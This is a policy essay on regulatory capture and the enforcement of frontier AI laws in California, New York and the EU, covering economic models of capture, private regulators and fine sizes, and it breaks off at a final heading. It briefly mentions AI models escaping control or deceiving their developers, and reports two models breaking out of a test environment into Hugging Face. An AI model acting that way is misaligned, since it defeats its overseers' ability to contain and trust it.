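# Regulatory capture, corporate influence and the enforcement of AI rules

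## What regulatory capture is and how AI rules are enforced

Regulatory capture is a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. Social scientists have written about it since the early 1970s, and it is now a concern in artificial intelligence. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that bind frontier developers, the companies that train the most computationally demanding AI models. There are few such companies, they are rich, and they know more about their models than any official does. They can influence both what these laws contain and how they are enforced, including checks on whether a company obeyed and penalties if it did not.

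### The two-part test

The definition comes from Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), who adapted it from research on other industries. An outcome counts as capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence on policymakers caused it. A bad law that legislators wrote without any company's involvement is an ordinary policy failure, and successful lobbying for a good law is not capture either.

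California's AI safety law, SB 53, shows why industry influence alone is not regulatory capture. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill lists Anthropic, a frontier developer, among the supporters, alongside civil society, labor and AI safety groups. Two business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. If Anthropic's support won the bill some votes, that would be industry influence on a law about the industry. It would be capture only if the law harmed the public, and a duty to publish safety plans and report accidents is hard to describe as harmful. The law also gives little support to the old suspicion that established companies welcome regulation because it keeps newcomers out. Its heaviest duties bind only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and Wharton's *SB 53* counts Anthropic among the companies the law covers.

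Other scholars use the word more loosely. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who defines capture as the process by which special interests affect any kind of state intervention. That definition would cover Anthropic's support for SB 53 and almost any letter from a company to a legislator, so calling something capture would no longer mean that something had gone wrong.

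The narrower test is also hard to apply, because people disagree about what is in the "public interest". When Wei and colleagues asked policy experts what AI regulation should achieve, the experts named 14 distinct goals, including harm prevention, innovation, privacy and legal certainty. Suppose a company persuades a legislature to raise the computing-power threshold for a safety law, so that the law covers fewer models. An observer who cares most about preventing harm sees capture, while one who cares most about innovation sees legislators fixing a mistake after hearing from people who understood the costs. Investigating the meetings further will not settle this disagreement, because the two observers may already agree on every fact about who met whom.

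A partial solution is to judge a rule against the purpose its legislature stated. SB 53's findings, for instance, name transparency and timely reporting of incidents, so an amendment that let companies hide incidents would plainly conflict with both. This test is limited because lobbying can also narrow the stated purpose. It is also hard to show that lobbying caused a change, since a legislature may weaken a bill because it fears a lawsuit or the loss of local jobs, and might have done so without any lobbying.

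### How companies reach policymakers

Lobbying is the direct attempt to persuade lawmakers or officials, usually through paid representatives. Campaign money affects who holds office and what officeholders fear at the next election. Some of it goes to candidates and some to super PACs. These are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them.

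The revolving door is the movement of people between government posts and jobs in the industry that government regulates. It can bring a regulator badly needed expertise, but it can also give an official a reason not to annoy a future employer.

Control of information is harder to spot. Companies choose which facts about their models to release, and officials who lack technical knowledge often have to ask the companies for it. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that this imbalance, together with fast innovation and concentrated resources, makes AI especially prone to capture.

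### The three laws

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 1, 2026. Its text, reproduced by the legal archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without human oversight, or escaping control. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents. They may not retaliate against safety staff who report dangers. Only the state attorney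 general can sue for civil penalties, which are sums paid to the state for breaking a rule and don't require a criminal conviction.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As the law firm Cooley explains in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, the legislature rewrote the act in early 2026 to resemble California's law, so the core duties are nearly the same. New York sets a shorter deadline for incident reports and also requires large developers to register with the state. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, called DIGIT, handles registration and receives the reports, while the attorney general brings the lawsuits.

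The EU AI Act is a much broader law, and only one part of it covers developers of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can perform many different tasks. These developers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Developers of the most advanced models have further safety and cybersecurity duties. The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

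### From bill to penalty

Enforceability is how far a regulator can apply a rule in practice, given the rule's scope, the regulator's information, staff and powers, and the penalty. The text of a bill sets some of these factors, and budgets, hiring and litigation determine the rest. A company that fails to stop a bill can still try to weaken its enforcement through these factors, without seeking repeal.

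Both state laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning, and reserve most duties for developers above the $500 million revenue threshold. A company can lobby to change these numbers, and the change will look technical to most people. Wei and colleagues heard that companies in Brussels had tried to raise the computing threshold in the AI Act and widen its exemption for open-source models. Even without lobbying, the state laws leave a gap, because all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents but only large ones face civil penalties for failing to do so.

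The central duty in both states is to write a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. The framework must address ten topics, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous and how it protects the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft. The company chooses the danger thresholds and safeguards itself, so it can weaken the rule by promising less. A commitment to "consider" outside testing, for example, is very hard to violate. California requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is a little stricter and requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. In either state, a company may loosen its framework later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days, and neither act forbids releasing a dangerous model.

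A vague framework is not capture under the two-part test, because the company that writes one has not influenced a policymaker. Capture would be involved if companies had lobbied for the wording that permits vague frameworks.

Regulators in California and New York see mostly what developers send them. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, as does a model deceiving its own developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The whistleblower part of SB 53 is wider and covers a theft of weights that leads only to property damage. The developer makes the first judgment about whether an event fits the definition, so it can weaken the rule by classing a borderline event as a routine fault or by taking its time to decide.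 California gives developers 15 days from "discovering" an incident to report it. New York gives them 72 hours from either discovering an incident or knowing enough to reasonably believe one has occurred, which leaves less room for slow internal reviews. Outsiders will have trouble catching a misclassification, because both states exempt the reports from public records laws and let developers redact trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish.

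The AI Office has stronger tools. It can demand documents and require access to models so that it can evaluate them itself. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, 2026). *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) puts the number of recipients at more than thirty. But these powers are of limited use when the office does not know what to ask about. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, 高 reported.

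Only the attorney general can seek civil penalties under SB 53, and the RAISE Act creates no right for private citizens to sue. If the attorney general of either state declines a case, nobody else can bring it under these provisions. A company can also try to remove the enforcer's authority by lobbying for preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. SB 53 would remain law, but by its own terms it would not apply wherever federal law preempts it. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that President Trump's executive order of December 2025 announced a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Cooley notes that the White House has urged Congress to preempt them. Both state laws still stood as of early December 2026.

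Legal powers have little effect without staff to use them. The EU's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when the Commission's powers began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Spangler reported that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, announced DIGIT's first full-time hire in September 2026, a deputy director who had been head of compliance at an AI security company. This is an example of the revolving door between industry and government, but it isn't evidence of capture, and a new regulator would struggle to find someone qualified who had never worked in the industry. The state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced her own enforcement unit on November 17 and was then still recruiting for it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A company can weaken offices this small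 by offering their few trained staff better-paid jobs. Cutting off funding would be harder in New York than in most places, because the RAISE Act charges DIGIT's running costs to the large developers.

Finally, the laws set different maximum penalties. California's is $1 million per violation, New York's is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one, and the EU's is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The state laws scale the penalty to severity but do not explain how to count violations, so a company can argue that it committed fewer. If a developer in New York files three incident reports late, the maximum is $7 million if a court counts three violations and $1 million if it counts one.

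The Commission also has sanctions other than fines. In September 2026 its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The state acts don't provide for such orders. New York forbids a large developer to operate a frontier model in the state without a current registration, but if a developer ignores the ban, DIGIT itself can impose only a penalty of $1,000 a day, plus any fees the developer owes.

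## Economic models of how firms influence regulators

A company may want a strict rule or a weak one, depending on whom the rule burdens. Economists have modelled this choice for more than fifty years, and their models describe two opposite failures. Rules can be so strict that they keep rivals out, or so weak or weakly enforced that they constrain nobody. Critics of AI laws make both complaints, sometimes about the same law.

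### Concentrated interests and a diffuse public

The oldest of these models is in George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Stigler assumes that industries, voters and political parties all rationally pursue their own interests. Parties need votes and money. Voters rarely get to vote on a single issue, so they have little reason to study most issues. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million people $1 and brings each of five firms $20 million. Few people would give up an afternoon to save $1, while each firm could spend millions on winning the rule and still profit. Stigler concluded that, generally, "regulation is acquired by the industry", though he allowed for exceptions such as heavy taxes on whiskey.

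Stigler expected firms to want control over entry more than cash, because a subsidy would attract newcomers who would share it. US oil import quotas cost consumers about $5 billion a year, although the industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash just as attractive. Stigler argued that refiners still preferred the quotas because they would have had to share the cash with every new refinery. His other examples include the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed US airlines and had not approved a new trunk line since its creation in 1938.

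Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article. He wanted to explain who gains from regulation, which is only half of the two-part test. An essay in ProMarket, an economics publication, criticizes him for overclaiming. That seems fair, because when he tested the theory on the licensing of occupations such as barbers and dentists, more than half of his estimates were statistically insignificant.

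In Sam Peltzman's 1976 model, a single official seeks political support, which he can get from firms by letting prices rise or from consumers by holding prices down. He lets the price rise until any further increase would lose him as much support from consumers as it gained him from firms. The price therefore ends up between the competitive level and the monopoly level. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, credit this broader view partly to the rise of powerful consumer groups. Applied to AI, the model implies that a serious accident would lead officials to tighten the rules because safety would now win more votes, even if the officials were no more honest than before.

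### An agency that can hide what it knows

Laffont and Tirole's model, published as a journal article in 1991, focuses on what regulators know, which Stigler and Peltzman say little about. The model includes a regulated monopoly, an agency and Congress. The firm knows whether it is efficient or inefficient, and the agency sometimes finds proof of which it is. The agency can hide proof but cannot invent it, so when it reports nothing, Congress cannot tell whether it found nothing or is hiding what it found.

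An efficient firm gains from the agency's silence, because Congress will then pay it as if its costs might be high. So the firm is willing to reward the agency for saying nothing. The reward could be a bribe, but Laffont and Tirole thought future jobs more common, and they also list friendship, campaign contributions to the agency's overseers and simply refraining from criticizing the agency in public. All of these are inefficient ways to pay someone. A bribe risks prosecution, and an official would rather have $1,000 than $1,000 worth of dinners. Let 1 + λ be what the firm must spend to give the agency one dollar's worth of benefit, G the firm's gain from silence, and B the bonus that the state pays for a truthful report. The agency will report truthfully if

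(1 + λ) × B ≥ G.

Suppose an inspector finds proof that a new AI model is easier to misuse than its developer has stated. If she reports it, the developer will have to delay the release, which will cost it $10 million. The developer can reward her for staying silent, perhaps with an overpaid consulting job some years later, but it must spend $4 for every $1 of benefit to her, so the most it can offer is worth $2.5 million. The state pays her a $1 million bonus for a documented finding. If the developer offers her a benefit worth $1.5 million, which costs it $6 million, and she accepts, she is $500,000 better off than if she had reported, the developer saves $4 million, and the public does not learn what she found.

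The state could stop this by raising the bonus to $2.5 million. It could also make the reward harder to deliver, for example by restricting later jobs in the industry, until each $1 of benefit cost the developer $10. Or it could reduce what the developer stands to lose from an honest report. If the report led to $4 million of extra safeguards instead of a $10 million delay, the existing bonus would be enough.

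In the original model, Congress combines the first and third remedies. It rewards the agency for reporting and moves the firm toward a contract that reimburses its costs, so that an efficient firm gains less by posing as an inefficient one. However, the firm then has less reason to cut costs. The reasoning behind the third remedy suggests a problem for AI laws, because a company will pay more to prevent a report that triggers a larger penalty. Raising fines without also protecting or rewarding inspectors could therefore make them more likely to stay silent.

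In the model's solution, the firm pays no bribe, because Congress designs the payments so that offering one would be unprofitable. The public still loses, through weaker incentives and the cost of the agency's rewards. Laffont and Tirole describe visible attempts at influence as only the "tip of the iceberg". Finding no bribes at an agency therefore doesn't show that the threat of capture is harmless.

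The model also implies that better-organized environmentalists can raise a polluting firm's profits. When Congress doesn't know the firm's costs, it settles for lower output. If pollution rises with output, environmentalists therefore benefit, as the firm does, when the agency withholds what it knows about those costs. But environmentalists who want the firm to install cleaner equipment benefit when the agency reports honestly. They have no power in the model, because an agency can only do a group a favor by withholding information. AI safety groups that want companies to disclose hazards are in the same weak position.

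Two assumptions in Laffont and Tirole's model fit AI badly. The first is that Congress maximizes social welfare, which they call "clearly an oversimplification". Companies fund super PACs because they think they can influence Congress. The second is that the agency's budget fixes its chance of finding proof. A company that faces a very small agency may not need to buy its silence, because the agency has found no proof to withhold.

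A later paper, *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023), shows that a firm may prefer to reward officials with future jobs rather than bribes because hiring is public. When a company hires a lenient official, every other official can see that it rewards leniency, which they would not learn from a secret payment. The paper nevertheless finds that a blanket ban on such jobs is usually less efficient than a rule that allows or forbids them depending on what the official reported.

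### Threats, help and a shared outlook

A company can also threaten officials who report honestly. The economists Ernesto Dal Bó and Rafael Di Tella modelled this in "Capture by Threat" (2003), and a 2006 paper with Pedro Dal Bó combined threats with bribes. In these models, an interest group can punish an official, for instance with a smear campaign or a lawsuit. Suppose the developer in the example above can credibly threaten the inspector with $1 million worth of legal trouble. Reporting now brings her a $1 million bonus and a $1 million loss, so even a small favor is enough to keep her silent. If she gives in, the developer never has to carry out the threat, so the threat costs it little and leaves little for an investigator to find. The 2006 paper also predicts that threats will lower the quality of officials, because capable people have better options than a job in which companies can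 hurt them.

Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff's "Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy" (2006) explains how lobbyists can influence legislators without bribes or threats. In this model, legislators care about more issues than they have the time and staff to work on. Lobbyists choose legislators who already agree with them and supply research, draft text and political intelligence. This help changes how hard a legislator works on an issue, but not her opinions. The model predicts that lobbyists will spend most of their time with allies, which would make little sense if they were trying to change minds.

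Much AI lobbying could work by helping legislators who already agree with a company. A legislator who sincerely believes that safety rules will hurt startups may have no time to write an amendment, so a company can write one for her. Another company can do the same for a legislator who sincerely fears AI. Neither legislator is corrupt, but if a company's help changes the law for the worse, the outcome is still capture.

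The law professor James Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, drops the assumption that regulators are fully rational. He argues that they are more likely to adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group, people they see as having high status, and people they know socially. He draws on experiments in which people favored members of arbitrary groups, and on one in which players offered more money to "stars" supposedly picked by a trivia quiz. He also describes a 2010 visit to a large bank by the team setting up a new consumer protection bureau. A bank executive introduced himself to someone he took for a member of the team. The person, who worked for the agency that supervised the bank, replied, "No, I'm one of you."

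Kwak's theory predicts that regulators will lean toward the people they resemble and mix with, whether or not those people work in industry. He contrasts bank supervisors with staff at the Environmental Protection Agency, who often join because they care about the environment. An AI office that hired mainly from safety nonprofits might lean toward strictness. This theory is very hard to test. An official who agrees with a company may have absorbed its outlook or may just find its arguments convincing, and Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, concedes that data that could distinguish the two are hard to find.

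### Do AI safety rules protect incumbents?

The charge that AI safety laws protect large companies is Stigler's theory applied to a new industry. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in a 2023 essay that some AI executives wanted a government-approved cartel, safe from startups and open-source competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear, and blamed it for state bills that he said were damaging startups. These suspicions had some basis, because Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had asked the US Senate in May 2023 for an agency that would license the most capable models. Licensing is the kind of entry control that Stigler described.

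The free-market think tank R Street offers a fuller version, based on the economist Bruce Yandle's story of bootleggers and Baptists. Both groups supported bans on Sunday liquor sales, Baptists for moral reasons and bootleggers because the bans removed their legal competitors. R Street casts safety advocates as the Baptists, most of them sincere, and large AI developers as the bootleggers. Competition gives the developers a motive. The technical lead has alternated among five or six companies, with another ten close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80% since 2023. Compliance costs weigh most on small firms, and the people with the most to lose are future founders, who have no lobbyists.

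This argument holds even if the safety rules work. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) summarizes Peltzman's later writing, which uses drug approval and banking as examples. Requiring proof that new drugs are safe and effective may well help patients, but large companies can afford to supply that proof far more easily than small innovators can. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 were meant to make banks safer, and many smaller banks left the market. A safety law can both benefit the public and reduce competition, and whether that amounts to capture depends on which effect is larger.

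The $500 million revenue threshold in California and New York spares startups the heaviest duties, however large their models. This threshold matters more as time passes. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that thresholds based on a model's characteristics will come to cover smaller firms, because today's frontier models will soon be ordinary. A law with only a computing threshold could therefore become an entry barrier without being amended. The revenue threshold largely prevents this, though companies approaching $500 million in revenue have reason to worry.

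The exemptions are still consistent with Stigler's theory. He expected small firms to have more influence in politics than in the market, and his example was the oil quotas, which gave the smallest refineries 11.4% of their daily oil use and the largest only 3.8%. The exemptions do contradict the narrower claim that these laws serve the largest developers at the expense of startups.

The other reply is that large companies have often fought the rules that supposedly protect them. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Wei and colleagues heard about lobbying in Brussels for a higher computing threshold, which would also have loosened the rules. Companies that wanted a barrier against newcomers would have had little reason to do either. Some AI companies and investors have also spent large sums on elections to oppose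 state regulation.

The two failures can be told apart by who would bear the burden of the changes a large company requests. If it asks for a lower revenue threshold, or for a licence that every developer must hold, it is probably trying to keep rivals out. If it asks for a higher threshold, longer deadlines or smaller penalties, it is trying to weaken the rules for itself. Most of the lobbying described above is of the second kind, and Altman's proposal is the main exception. After a law takes effect, a fall in the number of new developers would suggest the law is too strict, provided that similar places without it saw no such fall. Known violations that bring no investigation would suggest weakness.

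Anthropic's support for SB 53 doesn't fit either pattern neatly, but self-interest could explain it. Anthropic already published a safety framework, so a duty to publish one would cost it less than it would cost a large rival that had none. The advantage is weak, because OpenAI and Google had also published frameworks. A better test of Anthropic's motives would be whether it supports duties that it doesn't yet meet and that would cost it as much as they would cost its competitors.

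### Licensed private regulators

People who distrust government regulators often propose private ones. R Street wants developers, users and insurers to work out rules among themselves, with competition between providers of governance. *Law Proofing the Future* recommends relying on the general law of torts, contracts and crime, partly because incumbents distort technology-specific rules in their own favor. The most detailed scheme keeps the government involved. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to hire one. (Clark works at Anthropic, which such a scheme would bind.)

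The government would set outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and the private regulators would work out how to achieve them. They could write rules, inspect systems, build monitoring software and, with the government's authorization, collect fines. A company could switch regulators if another were cheaper or less cumbersome. A regulator that missed the government's targets could lose its licence, so regulators would in theory compete on cost rather than leniency. Hadfield and Clark think this competition would also attract investment and technical talent that public agencies can't.

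They apply the scheme to the risk that someone will use an AI model to make a biological weapon. Each frontier developer would have to hire a licensed company to attack its model's safeguards. A government panel of experts would license these companies if their testing justified "high confidence" that a model would not help terrorists, and would review their performance as methods improved.

In Ball's version, developers could choose to have their safety practices certified by a private body that the government authorizes and oversees. In exchange, they would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misuse their models. Laffont and Tirole's inequality suggests that the more valuable this protection is, the more a developer would pay for a certifier's silence.

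Hadfield and Clark give some reasons to think that private regulators would reduce capture. A government might have to watch five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies, it would receive information from several competing sources, and the regulators would have a motive to expose each other's cheating. But Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that a private regulator might help its customers evade the government's goals, and they cite two cases as warnings. Credit rating agencies faced neither liability for their errors nor formal government oversight before the 2008 financial crisis, and in the case of the Boeing 737 MAX, the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight was badly underfunded. R Street, by contrast, cites credit rating agencies as an example of private governance that works.

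Public regulators that depend on fees can fail in the same way. Kwak describes how the Office of Thrift Supervision, a US banking agency, seemingly tried to attract fee-paying banks by promising lax regulation. It allowed one of them, IndyMac, to backdate a capital injection so that the bank looked healthier than it was.

How the government pays private regulators also matters. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) simulated a market of 50 AI companies and 50 regulators. Each regulator chooses whether to invest in good detection tools, and the companies see its choice before they decide whether to develop AI safely. If the government pays regulators only for catching unsafe companies, the market becomes unstable, because good regulators deter companies from developing AI unsafely, so they catch nobody, earn nothing and stop investing. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators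 unless the government discovers that they missed unsafe behavior they should have caught.

This looks like the opposite of Laffont and Tirole's advice, which is to pay extra for bad news. The advice differs because Laffont and Tirole assume the firm's type is fixed and worry that the agency will hide it, while Bova and colleagues let companies change their behavior and worry that regulators will stop looking. An AI regulator could face both problems, and a payment scheme that solves one may worsen the other. Bova and colleagues' results don't settle whether companies would shop for lenient regulators, because their baseline model matches each company with a regulator.

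For frontier AI, the proposal would mostly shift capture to the private regulators and the government's experts. Hadfield and Clark concede that a market with only two or three developers could not support enough competing regulators, and frontier AI does not have many more, so a private regulator with four customers could not afford to lose one. Outcomes are also harder to measure than in their self-driving example, where a government can count car crashes. Because it can't wait for biological attacks to happen before judging a regulator, it would have to rely on its experts, whom both companies and private regulators would lobby. The government could assign regulators to developers at random to stop developers from shopping for a lenient one, but this would also remove most of the competition the scheme relies on.

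## How large a fine must be to deter a violation

Even a regulator free of corporate influence will deter violations only if breaking the rules costs companies more than it earns them. Economists have a simple formula for when that happens, and it shows why some current penalties for AI developers are too small to deter them.

### When a violation pays

The economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968) assumes that people commit offenses when they expect to do better that way than by spending their time and money on something else. On this view, offenders differ from other people in their costs and benefits rather than in their basic motives. The assumption is doubtful for murder but natural for a company deciding whether to finish its safety tests before a launch.

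Suppose an offense brings in an income of Y, and that with probability p a court convicts the offender and imposes a punishment that costs him f. His expected utility is

p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y),

where U converts an amount of money into how much he values it. A company that cares only about its average profit values every dollar equally, so the expression simplifies to Y − p × f. The offense pays if this is more than zero.

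A company that breaks a rule can also lose money in other ways, for example through lawsuits or departing customers. Let G be the gain from the violation, F the fine and L these other expected losses. A profit-seeking company complies if

p × F + L > G.

Here p, the detection probability, is the chance that a regulator finds and punishes the violation, and p × F is the expected penalty. The fine must therefore be larger than (G − L) / p. If regulators catch one violation in four and L is zero, the fine must be more than four times the gain. A fine equal to the gain leaves violators ahead on average unless regulators catch all of them.

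Nobody outside the company knows G, its gain from the violation. For an AI developer, G includes what the developer saved by skipping tests and, probably more important, whatever it earns by releasing a model before its competitors do.

For a company that cares only about its average outcome, doubling the fine deters as much as doubling the probability of detection. Doubling the fine is cheaper, because a fine only moves money to the state, while catching more violations means paying more inspectors. Becker's model therefore implies that the cheapest way to deter such offenders is to catch very few of them and punish those few extremely heavily. He thought English-speaking countries had tended to do this in the 18th and 19th centuries. But he noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very severe.

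People with experience of the courts tend to believe that certainty of punishment matters more than severity. In Becker's model, this is true only if offenders like taking risks. The studies he cited did find that certainty mattered more, but they covered seven felonies, including burglary and car theft, so they are weak evidence about how corporate boards behave.

### Delay and empty pockets

A company usually collects the gain from a violation at once and pays the fine years later. If it can earn a return of r a year on the money in the meantime, a fine of F paid after t years costs it only F / (1 + r)^t in today's money. At a return of 10%, that is 38% less than F for a fine five years away and 61% less for one ten years away. Unless the state charges interest, a company can profit from dragging out a case that it expects to lose.

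EU procedure allows long delays. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the European Commission five years from a violation, or from the end of a continuing one, to impose a fine. Each investigative step, such as a request for documents, restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten years. The time limit is paused while the EU's Court of Justice reviews a decision. A case could move much faster than these limits require, but the Commission can't fine a violation that it doesn't notice within those five years.

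Delay weakens a fine less if the fine is a share of revenue rather than a fixed dollar amount. The European Commission's *Article 101*, the part of the AI Act on fines for providers of general-purpose models, bases the maximum on turnover "in the preceding financial year". If that means the year before the decision, as it does in EU competition law, the maximum rises as the company grows.

A company also cannot pay more than it has. A startup with $50 million in assets will treat a $50 million fine and a $500 million fine alike, since either would bankrupt it. If it can gain $20 million from a violation that regulators catch one time in four, a fine would have to exceed $80 million to deter it, which is more than the startup could pay. A rich company could exploit this by putting a risky project in a thinly funded subsidiary. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have instructed courts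 to disregard a corporate structure that a developer had set up to avoid liability, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliates when deciding whether a developer is large, but it gives courts no similar instruction.

### Prices and sanctions

Becker's formula treats a fine as one more business cost, and many lawyers dislike it for that reason. The legal scholar Robert Cooter tried to reconcile the two views in a 1984 article, "Prices and Sanctions", which the Cato Institute's *Planning Their Way to Poverty* summarizes. Cooter defines a price as money the state takes for something it permits, and a sanction as a penalty for something it forbids. For example, a driver who stays ten minutes longer at a parking meter pays slightly more, while one who parks in front of a fire hydrant owes the whole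 fine from the first minute.

This jump in cost changes how people respond. A typical sanction is much more than enough to deter most people, so few would act differently if it were slightly larger or slightly more likely, but they care a lot about where the legal line is. With a price, many people are close to indifferent, so a small change in the amount will change what they do.

A fine smaller than the gain from a violation is in effect a price for committing it. For a company that gains $100 million, a $1 million fine is a 1% fee. Executives may still obey because they think they should, but a small fine can weaken that motive too. This happened at Israeli day-care centers, where more parents came late after the centers began fining them for it.

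Cooter also proposed that officials should set a price if they can measure the harm in each case but don't know how much of the activity is best, and use a sanction if they know what people ought to do but cannot measure the harm. A price is poorly suited to catastrophic AI risk, because nobody can reliably estimate the harm from a skipped safety assessment that happened to hurt no one. A sanction, however, requires officials to set the right standard of conduct, and California and New York have largely left that to the companies, which write the frameworks they must then follow.

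This limits what bigger fines could achieve in those states. If a real sanction makes people pay attention to exactly what a rule prohibits, a developer facing a $600 million penalty for violating its own framework would write one that was very hard to violate. Bigger fines would work better if the law also said what a framework must promise.

### Maximum penalties

The figures below come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, and Article 101. Those for SB 1047 come from the Assembly committee's analysis of June 2024 and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

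| Law | Maximum penalty | Conduct | How violations count |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | $1 million per violation | Failing to publish or send a required document; false or misleading statements about risk or compliance; failing to report an incident; breaking the developer's own framework | No definition of a single violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | The same four kinds as in California | No definition of a single violation or of "subsequent" |
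| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Intentional or negligent breach of the rules; withholding information or giving wrong information; ignoring measures the Commission requests; refusing access to a model | No count; gravity and duration affect the amount |
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed) | 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, then 30% | Breach of the bill's duties, such as safety testing and incident reporting (June 2024 version) | First and subsequent violations |

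SB 1047 would have capped fines at a percentage of a model's development costs, with a cap of 10 percent for a first violation. The percentages stayed the same as the bill was amended, but the costs they applied to changed. The June 2024 version counted all development costs except labor, while the bill later counted only computing costs. The bill covered a newly trained model only if its computing power cost more than $100 million, so the maximum fine for a first violation would have been at least $10 million.

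Under the two state laws that passed, the size of a fine depends heavily on how a court counts violations. If a developer ignores one promise in its framework for 300 days, it may have committed one violation or 300, and the company will argue for one. New York's law is also ambiguous about a "subsequent" violation, which could mean any violation after the first or only one that follows an earlier judgment. If it requires an earlier judgment, the maximum fine for three late incident reports falls from $7 million to $3 million, even if a court counts each report as a separate violation.

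The Commission can impose a large fine without proving many violations. The €15 million maximum matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million, because above that level 3% of turnover is the larger amount. Refusing to hand over information carries the same maximum fine as breaking the underlying rules, and Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that the Commission can fine a refusal on its own. If the maximum for refusal were lower, a company with something to hide could withhold the information and face a smaller fine.

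### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion can gain $100 million by skipping a safety assessment that it promised in its framework and that EU rules require. The detection probability is one half. The company expects no other losses and pays any fine at once. Training the model used $1 billion of computing power, which matters only for SB 1047. Each row assumes that only one law applies, that there is a single violation, and that the fine is the maximum. The break-even probability, G / F, is the detection probability above which skipping the assessment is unprofitable.

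| Law | Maximum fine | Expected penalty | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | $0.5 million | Impossible (10,000%) |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | $1.5 million | Impossible (about 3,300%) |
| SB 1047, first violation | $100 million | $50 million | 100% |
| SB 1047, later violation | $300 million | $150 million | 33% |
| EU AI Act | $600 million | $300 million | 17% |

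Under SB 53, the company would skip the assessment even if it were certain to be caught, so adding inspectors would not deter it. If the probability of detection were one half, the attorney general would have to persuade a court to count more than 200 violations to change the company's decision.

SB 53's fine may still deter some violations. At the same detection probability, it outweighs any gain below $500,000. That may be enough to make a company publish a routine document or file an uncontroversial report on time, since these tasks take a few people a few days. The fine is too small when the gain comes from releasing a model sooner, or when the report would be seriously embarrassing.

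The EU's 3% figure is a ceiling, and Article 101 requires fines to be proportionate. Regulators often impose much less than the maximum, and a company will base its decision on what it expects to pay. To deter the company in the example, the Commission would have to fine it more than $200 million, or 1% of its revenue. If the company expected to pay five years later and assumed a 10% annual return, the necessary fine would rise to about $322 million.

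### How small concessions multiply

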